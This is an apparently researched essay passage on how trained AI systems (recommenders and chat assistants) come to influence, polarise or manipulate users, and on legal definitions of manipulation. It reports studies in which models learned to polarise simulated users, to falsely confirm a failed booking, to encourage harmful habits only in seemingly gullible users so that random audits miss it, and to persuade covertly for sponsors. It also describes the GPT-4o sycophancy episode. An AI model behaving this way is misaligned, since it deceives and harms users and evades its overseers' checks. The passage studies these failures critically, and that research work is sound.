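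In the example, the best policy for the app that counts both clicks is to show alarming articles, which gives an E[*U*] of 1.3. If the app showed the same articles but the reader had the tastes she would have had after a calm morning, she would click on the evening article with a probability of 0.5, and the total would fall to 1.0. The other 0.3 comes from changing her tastes, so the app has an incentive to influence them. The app that counts one click has no such incentive, because it gets 0.6 whatever happens to her tastes by the evening.

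Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. Designers can check for such a chain before building anything. But the diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is. If the alarming morning raised the evening probability only to 0.65, the arrows would be the same, but the calm articles would earn more. The definition also leaves out side effects. If the calm articles happened to turn the reader into a keen gardener, the app that counts one click would have changed her tastes without any incentive to.

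### Programs that were supposed to look one step ahead

An objective that counts only the current round's reward may not prevent influence over users from becoming a sub-goal, because the way a system is trained can make later rewards matter again. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, though only in simulated settings.

In one test, a program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns it half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but lowers its score in the next round by a full point. Always cooperating averages zero points a round, and always defecting averages minus half a point. Krueger and colleagues trained the programs on the current round alone, so they should have learned to defect, and with ordinary training they did.

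The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. A program that has been cooperating gets an extra point in the round that decides which copies survive, so it tends to outscore the defectors. Selection therefore rewarded an effect that each copy's own training ignored. Even without this selection, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the reward for each action, produced programs that cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. When those programs cooperated, they had usually cooperated in the round before as well, so the method attributed the reward for the previous move to the current one.

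Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news feed in which a small neural network chose the top article and learned to predict clicks. Seeing a topic at the top always made users more interested in it, and users who disliked the top article came back less often. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left.

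The researchers built these effects on users into the simulation, so it can't show that real feeds have them. But the experiment shows how a company could reward long-term influence by accident. Suppose its engineers train ten feeds only to get the next click, test each for a month and keep the one that gets the most visits in the last week. They will tend to pick a feed that has changed people's habits so that they visit more often, even though none of the feeds was trained to do that.

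### Polarising a user in order to please her

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built a simulation in which a recommender could gain by first showing people articles they disliked. The recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. In the simulation, articles from the opposing side made users more attached to their own side. This rule greatly simplifies findings that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

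The researchers trained a Q-learning program on five simulated users. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 0.4 probability of clicking on a left-wing article and 0.1 each for centrist and right-wing articles. The program learned a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed left-leaning users left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed what they liked. In the second quarter, it showed them mainly right-wing articles, although they seldom clicked on these. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing articles to these users, who had become more left-wing. With right-leaning users, it swapped left-wing and right-wing articles.

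This can increase the total number of clicks. Suppose that seven right-wing articles raise the strong left user's probability of clicking on a left-wing article from 0.4 to 0.6. The program gets 0.3 fewer clicks from each of the seven than it would from a left-wing article, or 2.1 fewer in all. Over the last 15 recommendations, it gets 15 × 0.2 = 3 extra clicks.

The program couldn't polarise the centrist user, and it recommended what he already liked. That makes it more likely that the pattern with the other users depended on their opinions changing. The strategy also worked on new simulated users who weren't in its training. But Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a crude alternative, which recommended at random ten times and then stuck with the source that had done best, earned similar rewards. Polarising users was therefore hardly necessary to earn these rewards, yet repeated training kept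 producing the same strategy.

### Tastes that are easier to satisfy

Recommenders get more engagement from users with some tastes than from users with others, perhaps because more material matches those tastes or because people who have them choose more predictably. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle, and made users in two regions of the circle choose more predictably. They compared recommenders trained for immediate engagement with others trained for engagement over a series of recommendations.

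The long-horizon recommender pushed most users' preferences into one small region, and the short-horizon recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly. The long-horizon one earned more engagement, 7.49 against 5.71 on the simulation's scale. But when Carroll and colleagues scored the same recommendations by the preferences users had started with, the short-horizon recommender got 1.99 and the long-horizon one got −0.08, which means the long-horizon one was showing users almost nothing they would originally have liked.

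Two years later, Carroll, Foote and colleagues worked out the general problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who doesn't want to see them. He rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates every later showing at +100. The ratings he gives at the time add up to zero after two rounds and +100 after three. If the system maximizes that total over more than two rounds, its best policy is to convert him.

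They also prove a more general result for a simple class of cases, in which a person can have one of two sets of preferences and can't change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, then a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile. In the news app, suppose that alarming the reader stopped her from clicking on anything for three days. The app would lose the 3.6 clicks that six articles would have earned if she had stayed calm. It would then gain 0.2 clicks an article and make up the loss in 18 articles.

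These results show that a system can learn to change people's tastes if doing so raises its reward enough, but not how often real feeds do it. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. They had deliberately chosen a simulation in which the incentive would have an effect. Dezfouli and colleagues did test a trained program on 157 people, as described earlier, but it steered their choices between two squares during one session, which is very different from changing what they like.

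### A side effect, a learned tendency or a plan

A system can change people without using that change as a means to anything. Calm articles that turn a reader into a gardener, for example, may do so as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues would still count this as influence, because they compare a person's preferences with what they would have been if the system had done nothing. On their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes such a difference, even as a side effect. Everitt and colleagues define the incentive more narrowly. The broader definition suits someone worried about what happens to readers, because a change may be bad for them even if it doesn't help the system meet its objective.

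A system has a learned tendency to influence people if training made the influence more likely because it brought in reward. To distinguish this from a side effect, Kasirzadeh and Evans ask what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences. If the system would have made different recommendations there, it exploits user tampering. In that world, the alarming article would earn 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 clicks, and the app that counts both clicks would show the calm article instead, so this app meets the test for a learned tendency. The app that counts one click would show the calm article in both worlds.

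To have an explicit plan, the system would also have to represent how an article will change the reader, and choose the article because it expects that change to bring more clicks. The program that polarised its users had no separate record of anyone's opinions and no description of how articles change them, although it behaved as if it had such a plan, profiling users, polarising them and then giving them what they liked. It recorded only how many articles of each kind it had shown a user and how many the user had clicked on, and used these counts to estimate the reward that each recommendation would lead to.

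The difference between a tendency and a plan may not matter much to the user, who gets the same articles either way, but it matters more to anyone trying to predict what the system will do in a new situation. If users stopped reacting to opposing articles, a program with only a tendency to show them early in a session might keep doing so, at least until further training changed its behaviour. A program with a plan and an accurate model of its users could stop at once, or find another way to polarise them.

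### Training chat assistants on thumbs-up ratings

A chat assistant can also earn better ratings by influencing the person who gives them. Companies usually pay people to rate sample answers, but thumbs-up ratings from users are free and plentiful. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model learns from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its maker had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the model to produce more replies like those with a thumbs-up and fewer like those with a thumbs-down.

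In one of the four settings, users described a harmful habit that they wanted to continue, and the model learned to encourage them. In another, users asked about politics, and the model learned to agree strongly with whatever opinion it could infer they held, however extreme. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued.

In the third setting, the model tried to book a travel ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down if the model told them about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through, to act as if it hadn't tried yet, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

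Most of these replies can earn good ratings without changing what the user wants. A man who already wants to go on drinking gives a thumbs-up to the reply that tells him to, and the user with the false booking is pleased because she has been deceived. The model can learn to give both kinds of reply from immediate ratings. The fourth setting is closer to the news app. Users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying cigarettes, and the simulation gave those who did it a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the harms, and many more users went ahead. The advice raised ratings by influencing the user's decision. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic, because real users often won't enjoy the harmful choice or credit the assistant for it.

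At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad replies. The researchers then changed the conversations about harmful habits so that only some users did. Background descriptions implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage their habits while still giving the others suitable advice. Telling the two groups apart was probably easier than it would be with real people, since the clues were in the text that the model read. But real users also tell chatbots a good deal about themselves.

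Such selective behaviour would be hard to find by checking random conversations. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 50 users has about a 36 percent chance of including none of them (0.98⁵⁰). The trained models often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language than they had before training.

The researchers also let the trained models write their reasoning in private before replying, and looked for signs of a plan. Some of this reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation. More often, the models gave bad arguments for the replies that training had rewarded, although they had not written any reasoning during training. This fits a learned tendency better than a plan, but it isn't conclusive, because a model's written reasoning may not show how it arrives at its reply.

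### Training for sales, votes and engagement

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each one, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, read both and each picked one, and the researchers trained the model on the winning version. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience had said about each version. They then used GPT-4o to check messages about items not used in training for false or harmful content.

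The table gives the percentage of messages with each fault before and after training by the second method.

| Fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
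| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's rate of disinformation on social media, which fell by more than a quarter. The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation on social media, is for Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of posts, or about 31 more posts in a thousand.

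The abstract makes the trade-off between honesty and success look clearer than it was. It pairs a 4.9 percent gain in votes with a 22.3 percent rise in disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen under the other training method. Qwen's sales pitches also became less accurate, yet they won only about half a percentage point more contests than an even split. Misrepresentation doesn't seem to have been useful for sales in that case, and may have been a side effect of training on a certain style of writing. Qwen's social media posts fit the idea of a sub-goal better, because they won 7.5 points more than an even split while disinformation nearly tripled. To show that the disinformation helped, the researchers would still have to remove the false claims and see whether the posts still won.

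El and Zou did check one result on people. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants picked the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent. So training on a simulated audience can produce text that real people prefer, but the test didn't show that the false claims persuaded them.

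### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has reported a related problem outside a simulation. On April 25, 2025, it released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

In a post the following week, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. Williams and colleagues had studied this mechanism a few months earlier. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, so we can't tell from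 its account how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

The release decision also favoured the agreeable version. In a small trial, users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy, and the company released the model. Like the engineers who keep the feed with the most visits, OpenAI selected a model partly by how well users responded to it.

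The simplest explanation for the model's behavior in this account is that training made agreeable replies more likely because people rated them well. Nothing in the account suggests that the model planned to make users dependent or change their opinions. Agreeable replies may have made some users surer of bad ideas, but that would be a side effect unless the users' greater certainty also led to better ratings.

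### Shorter horizons

The simplest remedy is to train systems only on immediate rewards. The news app then goes back to showing calm articles. This can prevent influence that takes several steps, as well as influence that lowers reward at first but raises it later.

However, Carroll and colleagues point out that a short horizon can hide the drawbacks of influence. Suppose a video site gets 0.9 clicks from clickbait today but only 0.2 tomorrow because people feel cheated, while honest titles get 0.6 on both days. A system that counts only today's clicks picks the clickbait, but one that counts both days picks the honest titles because they get 1.2 clicks in total, compared with 1.1 for clickbait. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

 

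A short horizon also doesn't help when influence is rewarded immediately, as it was for the model that encouraged harmful habits, which was rated after a single reply. And as Krueger and colleagues found, selection among systems can reward later effects even if each system's own training ignores them. They tried to prevent this by moving the competing programs between copies of the simulated world, so that the benefits of each program's influence went to the next program. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the news feed.

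### Leaving the path out of the reward

Another remedy is to keep the long horizon but not count rewards that come through changes in the user. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses the term "delicate state" for things that a system should have no incentive to control. If the reader's tastes are treated as delicate state, the app scores the evening article as if the morning one had not changed them. The alarming articles then score 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 and the calm ones 1.2, so even the app that counts both clicks shows the calm ones.

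Everitt and colleagues suggest a practical version for feeds. A separate model predicts what the original user would click on, and those predictions, instead of actual clicks, determine the feed's reward. Changing the user's opinions would then not increase the reward. The predictions must leave out the effect of earlier posts, perhaps by estimating how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own.

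Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people's interests also change for reasons unrelated to the feed. If a user becomes interested in politics after talking to a friend, a feed that relies on an old model of her will keep showing her very little political content. The operator could update the model from her recent clicks, but the feed has influenced those clicks, so the update may bring back the incentive to influence her. To avoid this, the operator would have to know which changes the feed caused.

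A system that judges everything by a person's original preferences can even end up changing those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves his original ambition encourages him to become one. He then hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

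Removing a system's incentive to change people doesn't give it an incentive to keep them the same. The calm articles could still lead the reader to take up gardening. Krueger and colleagues think having neither incentive is often preferable, since a system with an incentive to preserve people's preferences might keep good arguments from them.

### Penalising changes in taste

A designer who also wants to discourage side effects can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the user's tastes change. In the news app, any penalty above 0.1 clicks would make the calm articles the better choice. Deciding which changes to penalise and measuring them are both difficult.

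Carroll and colleagues compare a user's preferences with those she started with and those she would have developed if the recommender had shown her items at random. They treat both sets as fairly safe and call the second "natural preference shifts". Their training rewards recommendations that she would also have liked with those preferences, which they estimate using a model trained on records of what past users saw and chose.

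In the simulation, this method raised the long-horizon recommender's score, measured by users' original preferences, from −0.08 to 6.21. The training directly rewarded this score, so the improvement shows that the method can work, but not that the score is a good measure. Engagement fell about 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper calls this loss slight, but a company that sells advertising would probably disagree.

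A random feed is also questionable as the natural baseline, because a person who sees random videos for a year will develop tastes that depend on what people happen to upload. The penalty also discourages good changes. If a feed introduces someone to astronomy and she comes to love it, her new interest counts against the feed unless random videos would have led her to the same interest.

Carroll and colleagues later considered a rule that would allow good influence. A system may influence someone only if she would rate its behaviour at least as highly as doing nothing, whichever of her possible preferences she judged it by. This rules out converting Bob, because he would object under his original preferences. But in Bob's case, and probably in many others, the only policy that meets the rule is to do nothing. Each of the eight objectives they compare either risks bad influence or is too cautious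 to be of much use.

### Cleaning up the ratings

Williams and colleagues tried two more direct remedies for chat assistants. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data did little to reduce harmful replies, but it improved the models' scores on safety tests. Having another language model remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation that the filtering model missed.

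An operator could also ask for ratings later. If travellers rated the booking assistant after their trip, those who had arrived at the airport without a ticket would give its false confirmation a thumbs-down. This should work when users eventually discover the lie, but it works less well when the advice has changed the user. Bob, asked a year later, would give the conspiracy theories a thumbs-up.

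## Whether the influence must be intended

A news company's app that is trained to get clicks may end up showing alarming stories because readers click on them more, even if nobody at the company wanted to alarm anyone. The app may have both nudged and manipulated its readers if the effect on them is enough, but it may have done neither if nudging and manipulation require someone who means to influence people.

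Ordinary nudges raise the same problem. A supermarket might keep its milk at the back because the refrigerators have to be near the loading bay. Customers who come in for milk then walk past the biscuits, and some buy a packet. Thaler and Sunstein's definition leaves out motive, so the position of the milk is a nudge even if the manager has never thought about biscuits. Hansen's definition covers only attempts to influence people, so it would exclude the milk's position. Mills and Sætra also describe choice architects as influencing people intentionally. They know of no conscious nudge that wasn't part of a strategy for reaching some objective, though the word "conscious" makes this almost true by definition.

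It matters little whether nudging must be intended. The customer buys the same biscuits either way, and a manager who notices the pattern and keeps the milk there because of it is nudging on both definitions. Intent matters more for manipulation, because calling something manipulation accuses someone, and if no one intended the influence there may be no one to accuse.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

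Susser and colleagues' hidden-influence account requires intention, and some recent work on AI keeps that requirement. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) divides manipulation into an intention to change someone's decision, an incentive to change it, and plausible deniability. The pharmacy chain that tells its assistant to suggest the own-brand painkiller first fits this description well. It intends to change what customers buy, profits if they do, and can reply that the painkiller works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" a person's capacity to reason. Anyone who applies this definition to a language model has to decide what it would mean for the model to act deliberately.

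*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that accounts of manipulation requiring an intention to trick people miss two kinds of case. A person may pass on manipulative material without knowing it, as when a charity worker asks a chatbot for a fundraising letter and posts it without noticing that it works entirely by making readers feel guilty. The system may also manipulate people by itself, although most people think AI systems have no intentions. The paper suggests that this unintended manipulation may be a greater threat than people who use AI to manipulate on purpose.

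Other definitions do not require intention. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) counts an AI system as manipulative if it covertly steers a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. The philosopher Marcia Baron takes a position in between, holding that a manipulator need only have some aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. The news company had an aim, and if it saw signs that its app was upsetting people and did nothing, it was arguably reckless. Baron's account can therefore apply to the company without anyone having to decide what the app intended.

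### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) focuses on manipulation that a system's designers did not intend. It distinguishes possible definitions by whether they require an incentive, intent, covertness or harm. These criteria are useful for assessing the pharmacy's assistant, the alarming news app, and a chat assistant that flatters people because users rated flattery highly.

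A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward the system gets in training. The news app got an extra tenth of a click a day by alarming readers, and the flattering assistant got better ratings. The pharmacy chain has an incentive to sell painkillers, but its assistant doesn't, because training rewarded the assistant for following instructions and not for sales. A system may also fail to act on an incentive because it has too little data to learn which behaviour increases its reward. And a language model can pick up manipulative behaviour from novels and web pages in its training text rather than from its objective.

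Carroll and colleagues use "intent" for systems that reliably act on such incentives. By their definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as engaging in a "reasoning or planning process for how the behaviour impacts some objective". They stress that this leaves open whether the system has a mind and does not excuse its designers. It is hard to say what would count as such a process, and they discuss several proposals.

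In Hal Ashton's proposal, a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The news app could have shown a calm article in the morning. It can observe evening clicks, it benefits from them, and its estimates of later reward perhaps count as foresight. So it arguably intends the extra clicks. But it has no record of the reader's mood, so it can't observe her alarm and doesn't intend it. The company, too, probably intended the extra clicks but not the alarm.

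Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose that a system intends an action if it had an alternative and estimated that the action was at least as good as any other. Showing the alarming article meets this condition, because the app estimates that it will bring more clicks over the day. But nearly everything a well-trained system does also meets it, including showing kitten pictures to people who like kittens. The test may identify intended actions, but not which of them are attempts to influence someone's state of mind. Both proposals also require knowing the system's goals and model of the world, which are hard to extract from a language model.

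Another way to test for intent is to change the situation and see whether the system adapts. Kenton and colleagues define an agent roughly as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system's behaviour looks planned if it adapts in ways that maintain its influence on a person. Suppose users came to dislike flattery. A finished model would keep flattering them until its makers retrained it, so the model alone would fail the test, but the model together with its training process would pass. A model that flatters only the users who enjoy it already adapts within a conversation. The models that Williams and colleagues trained did something similar when they encouraged harmful habits only in users who seemed gullible. Such targeting is better evidence of intent, in this sense, than flattering everyone.

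A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent can include too much. A news app that is still learning may show a reader an alarming article at random, and the article may upset her in a way she can't trace to the app. The influence is covert and harmful, and the app's objective rewards it, but the app might never do it again. Carroll and colleagues think calling this manipulation would be too lax. But there is no agreed way to measure intent or to decide how much of it is enough, so intent is a poor target for anyone trying to reduce manipulation.

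Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. The pharmacy's customer doesn't see the instruction, the reader doesn't know why she got that headline, and the flattered user sees the praise but doesn't know that training favoured it. Carroll and colleagues leave open which of these facts a person must be unaware of for the influence to be covert. They argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if she assents to it and coercion if she doesn't. This division seems too simple for Klenk's Marianne, who knew that the radicals she followed were provoking her. She may not have welcomed their influence, but nobody was forcing her to read them.

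Whether an influence harms someone doesn't depend on whether anyone intended it. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues cite, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Own-brand painkillers are usually cheaper than branded ones with the same active ingredient, so the pharmacy's customer may well be better off for following a suggestion the chain made for its own profit. The reader and the flattered user may be worse off, though nobody planned it. A definition that requires a human intention would include the pharmacy's suggestion but exclude the other two cases, which are more likely to do harm.

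Some researchers avoid judgements about harm by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this definition would include a program that chooses the order of maths exercises so that pupils learn more. Such a program exists to change what pupils believe about maths, and a pupil can ask for that influence.

### The restaurant that can't explain its menus

If no one intended an influence, perhaps no one is responsible for it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn from their errors. We normally hold people responsible for what they can foresee and control, but the makers of such a machine can't foresee or control some of what it does. It then seems unfair to blame them for those actions, and pointless to blame the machine.

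Mills and Sætra answer this argument with their example of a restaurant app. The app also uses what the company knows about each guest from its many other shops and services. Suppose it puts cocktails at the top for a guest who has been trying to drink less. No one at the company chose to do this, and no one can explain it.

Mills and Sætra reply that a nudge hardly ever passes directly from one person to another. Someone changes a form or puts up a poster, and other people encounter it after the designer has gone. The distance between the restaurant and its guest is therefore not new, but a "veil of complexity" now hides the people involved. Developers programmed the system, people chose and prepared its data, and the restaurant decided to use it. Someone also told it to maximise profit, and someone decided that it could rearrange the drinks. Mills and Sætra hold that responsibility goes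 with control, and that these people have control because they set the system's parameters.

Mills compares the problem to the case of a driver who runs a red light because her brakes have failed. Her responsibility depends on whether she neglected to have the car serviced or the manufacturer overlooked a fault. He thinks the worst answer is that it was just bad luck. He calls the responsibility gap for such AI systems "an illusion".

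The comparison is good, but it doesn't quite support that conclusion. If the driver had her car serviced on time and the manufacturer tested it properly, neither may deserve blame. Similarly, the list of people behind the menu shows that people caused it, but not that any of them could have expected it to tempt this guest with cocktails. The restaurant is harder to excuse if it could have used a simpler system. Mills and Sætra suggest that practitioners ask whether they could predict and explain how a randomly chosen person will be nudged. This restaurant could not, and it went ahead anyway. Even if nobody deserves blame for the first evening, the company can still owe the guest an answer and a change to the menu, because it is the one that can provide them.

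Human oversight is harder when control is divided. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop at which 30 experts discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. One agent may combine a model, tools, data and services from different suppliers. They write that human oversight works only if the person responsible has the power to intervene, enough information to understand what is happening, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. When a restaurant's app recommends cocktails, for example, the manager can switch it off but can't see why it chose them, while the software supplier has the records but never hears from the guest. *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* makes a related point, that the actions of many people and programs can each be morally negligible but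 together cause a morally serious result. Companies could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance who keeps the records and who handles complaints.

### Objective or effect in European law

Legal systems differ on whether manipulation must be intentional to be illegal. Carroll and colleagues note that the United States requires intent for financial market manipulation, while the United Kingdom does not. Most American laws on deceptive trade practices don't require proof of intent, but courts still treat intent as key evidence and have little precedent for finding it in an algorithm.

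The European Union's AI Act addresses the question in Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The article bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". It applies only if they do so "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person" or group, and if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Companies that break Article 5 risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of annual worldwide turnover (Pingen, 2025).

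The wording seems ambiguous, since "purposefully" suggests that intention matters and "or the effect" suggests that it doesn't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), published before the Act became law, proposed interpreting "purposefully" through Carroll and colleagues' idea of intent. A system would then act purposefully if it manipulated people in a systematic pattern that served some outcome, rather than by chance.

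The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) take a similar approach. In them, the European Commission interprets purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, or that "objectively aim" to do so. The ban can therefore apply to a system that manipulates people without any human intending it. The Commission mentions systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data, and systems that learn to win good ratings by manipulating the people who rate them. It also says that the objective of distorting behaviour may belong to the provider, the company using the system, or the system itself. An intention to distort behaviour is enough to meet that part of the test, but it isn't necessary.

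Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban, as long as the provider took suitable precautions where significant harm was reasonably likely. Similarly, the Commission says a chatbot's occasional false statements may not count as deceptive techniques if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and if the chatbot isn't meant for sensitive uses such as health or elections.

In one of the Commission's examples, a provider builds a well-being chatbot to encourage healthy habits, but the chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and urges them to exercise hard without rest or water. Some of them can reasonably be expected to follow the advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack. The ban applies even if the provider did not intend this, because the provider failed to take measures to prevent it.

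So the law holds a company responsible for even unintended harm if the company could have foreseen and prevented it, much as a driver might be responsible for a crash if she hadn't had her brakes serviced. A company therefore gains little by plausibly denying intent, and it may also struggle to claim ignorance. Carroll and colleagues point out that recommender companies have had to deliberately lower the ranking of angry posts and clickbait. A company that has done this knows what its ranking system tends to learn.

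In practice, the requirement of significant harm probably excludes far more cases than any requirement of intention would. The pharmacy chain intends to influence its customers, but a suggestion to buy its painkiller is unlikely to harm anyone seriously, and the Commission says ordinary advertising is not manipulative in itself. European consumer law has no such threshold and might still apply if the suggestion were misleading. An assistant that flatters someone about her holiday photographs does not meet the harm requirement either, but one that encourages a dangerous habit may.

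The news app is the hardest of the three to judge. One unpleasant morning is not significant harm, but the Commission counts anxiety, depression and insomnia caused by addictive design. An authority would also have to show that the app appreciably impaired readers' ability to make informed decisions. It would need to show only that a causal link to the harm was plausible, not that the harm had already happened. It would still need to know what the app showed to whom, which is difficult because companies may produce so many personalised versions of a page that they can't monitor or recover them all. The Commission normally asks how an average member of the affected group would respond, but it allows authorities to consider specific individuals when the influence is highly personalised.

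The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court could decide that "purposefully" requires more than a learned pattern. Article 5(1)(b), which bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, also refers to "the objective, or the effect" but doesn't contain the word "purposefully". It might therefore be easier to apply to a feed that has learned how to hold the attention of anxious teenagers.

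The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also regulates influence largely regardless of motive. Article 25 forbids platforms to design or run their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users. Article 27 requires them to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to change them. If a social feed learned to alarm people, as the news app did, the platform might explain that the feed ranks posts by how likely the user is to click on them. This would be true, but it wouldn't tell the user that the feed had learned to alarm people, because alarm was never one of the parameters.

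Under Article 38, the largest platforms and search engines must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. Without profiling, a feed couldn't learn what alarms a particular user, but if it ranked posts by total clicks, it might show the same alarming posts to everyone. Articles 34 and 35 are better suited to learned influence, because they require these companies to assess and reduce systemic risks and to examine how their recommender systems contribute to them, whatever the designers intended.

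## Whether people notice the steering and can resist it

A shopper who knows that an assistant works for the seller can discount its advice, check it elsewhere or leave. Researchers have given chat assistants hidden goals to find out how often users notice them and whether noticing helps.

### One book in five

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, gave 2,012 American e-book readers a catalogue of 5,495 real titles and asked each person to pick one to receive after the study. A random draw made one in five of the displayed books "sponsored". Because the draw was random, people would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time if promotion had no effect, and anything above that is uplift.

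One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to an assistant running on one of five recent models, which showed them a row of books with the sponsored one first. In the placement group, the assistant described all the books neutrally. In the persuasion group, it was told to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. Another group got the same persuasion, but was warned beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and each of those products had a "Sponsored" label. In the last group, the assistant was told to persuade people without letting them notice.

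| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search, placement only | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting an item first is a classic nudge, like placing fruit at eye level. In the chat, it raised the share of sponsored choices about 7 points above the 20% expected by chance. That is an increase of about a third, which is respectable for a nudge. The 4.4-point difference from the search page was not statistically significant. The persuasion group also saw the sponsored book first, but chose sponsored books 34.4 points more often than the placement group, so most of the influence came from what the assistant said. The five models did not differ significantly in any of the groups.

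Debates over feeds and shops are usually about which items come first. An assistant also writes the descriptions, so a rule covering only the order of the books would have missed most of the effect in this experiment.

The models praised the sponsored books more warmly and related them to the tastes the customer had described. They gave the other books shorter, flatter descriptions and more caveats. They rarely made outright false claims. Customers were especially likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had been discouraging about the alternatives. However, the models chose what to say in each conversation, so this correlation may partly reflect the kind of customer they were talking to.

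### Who noticed

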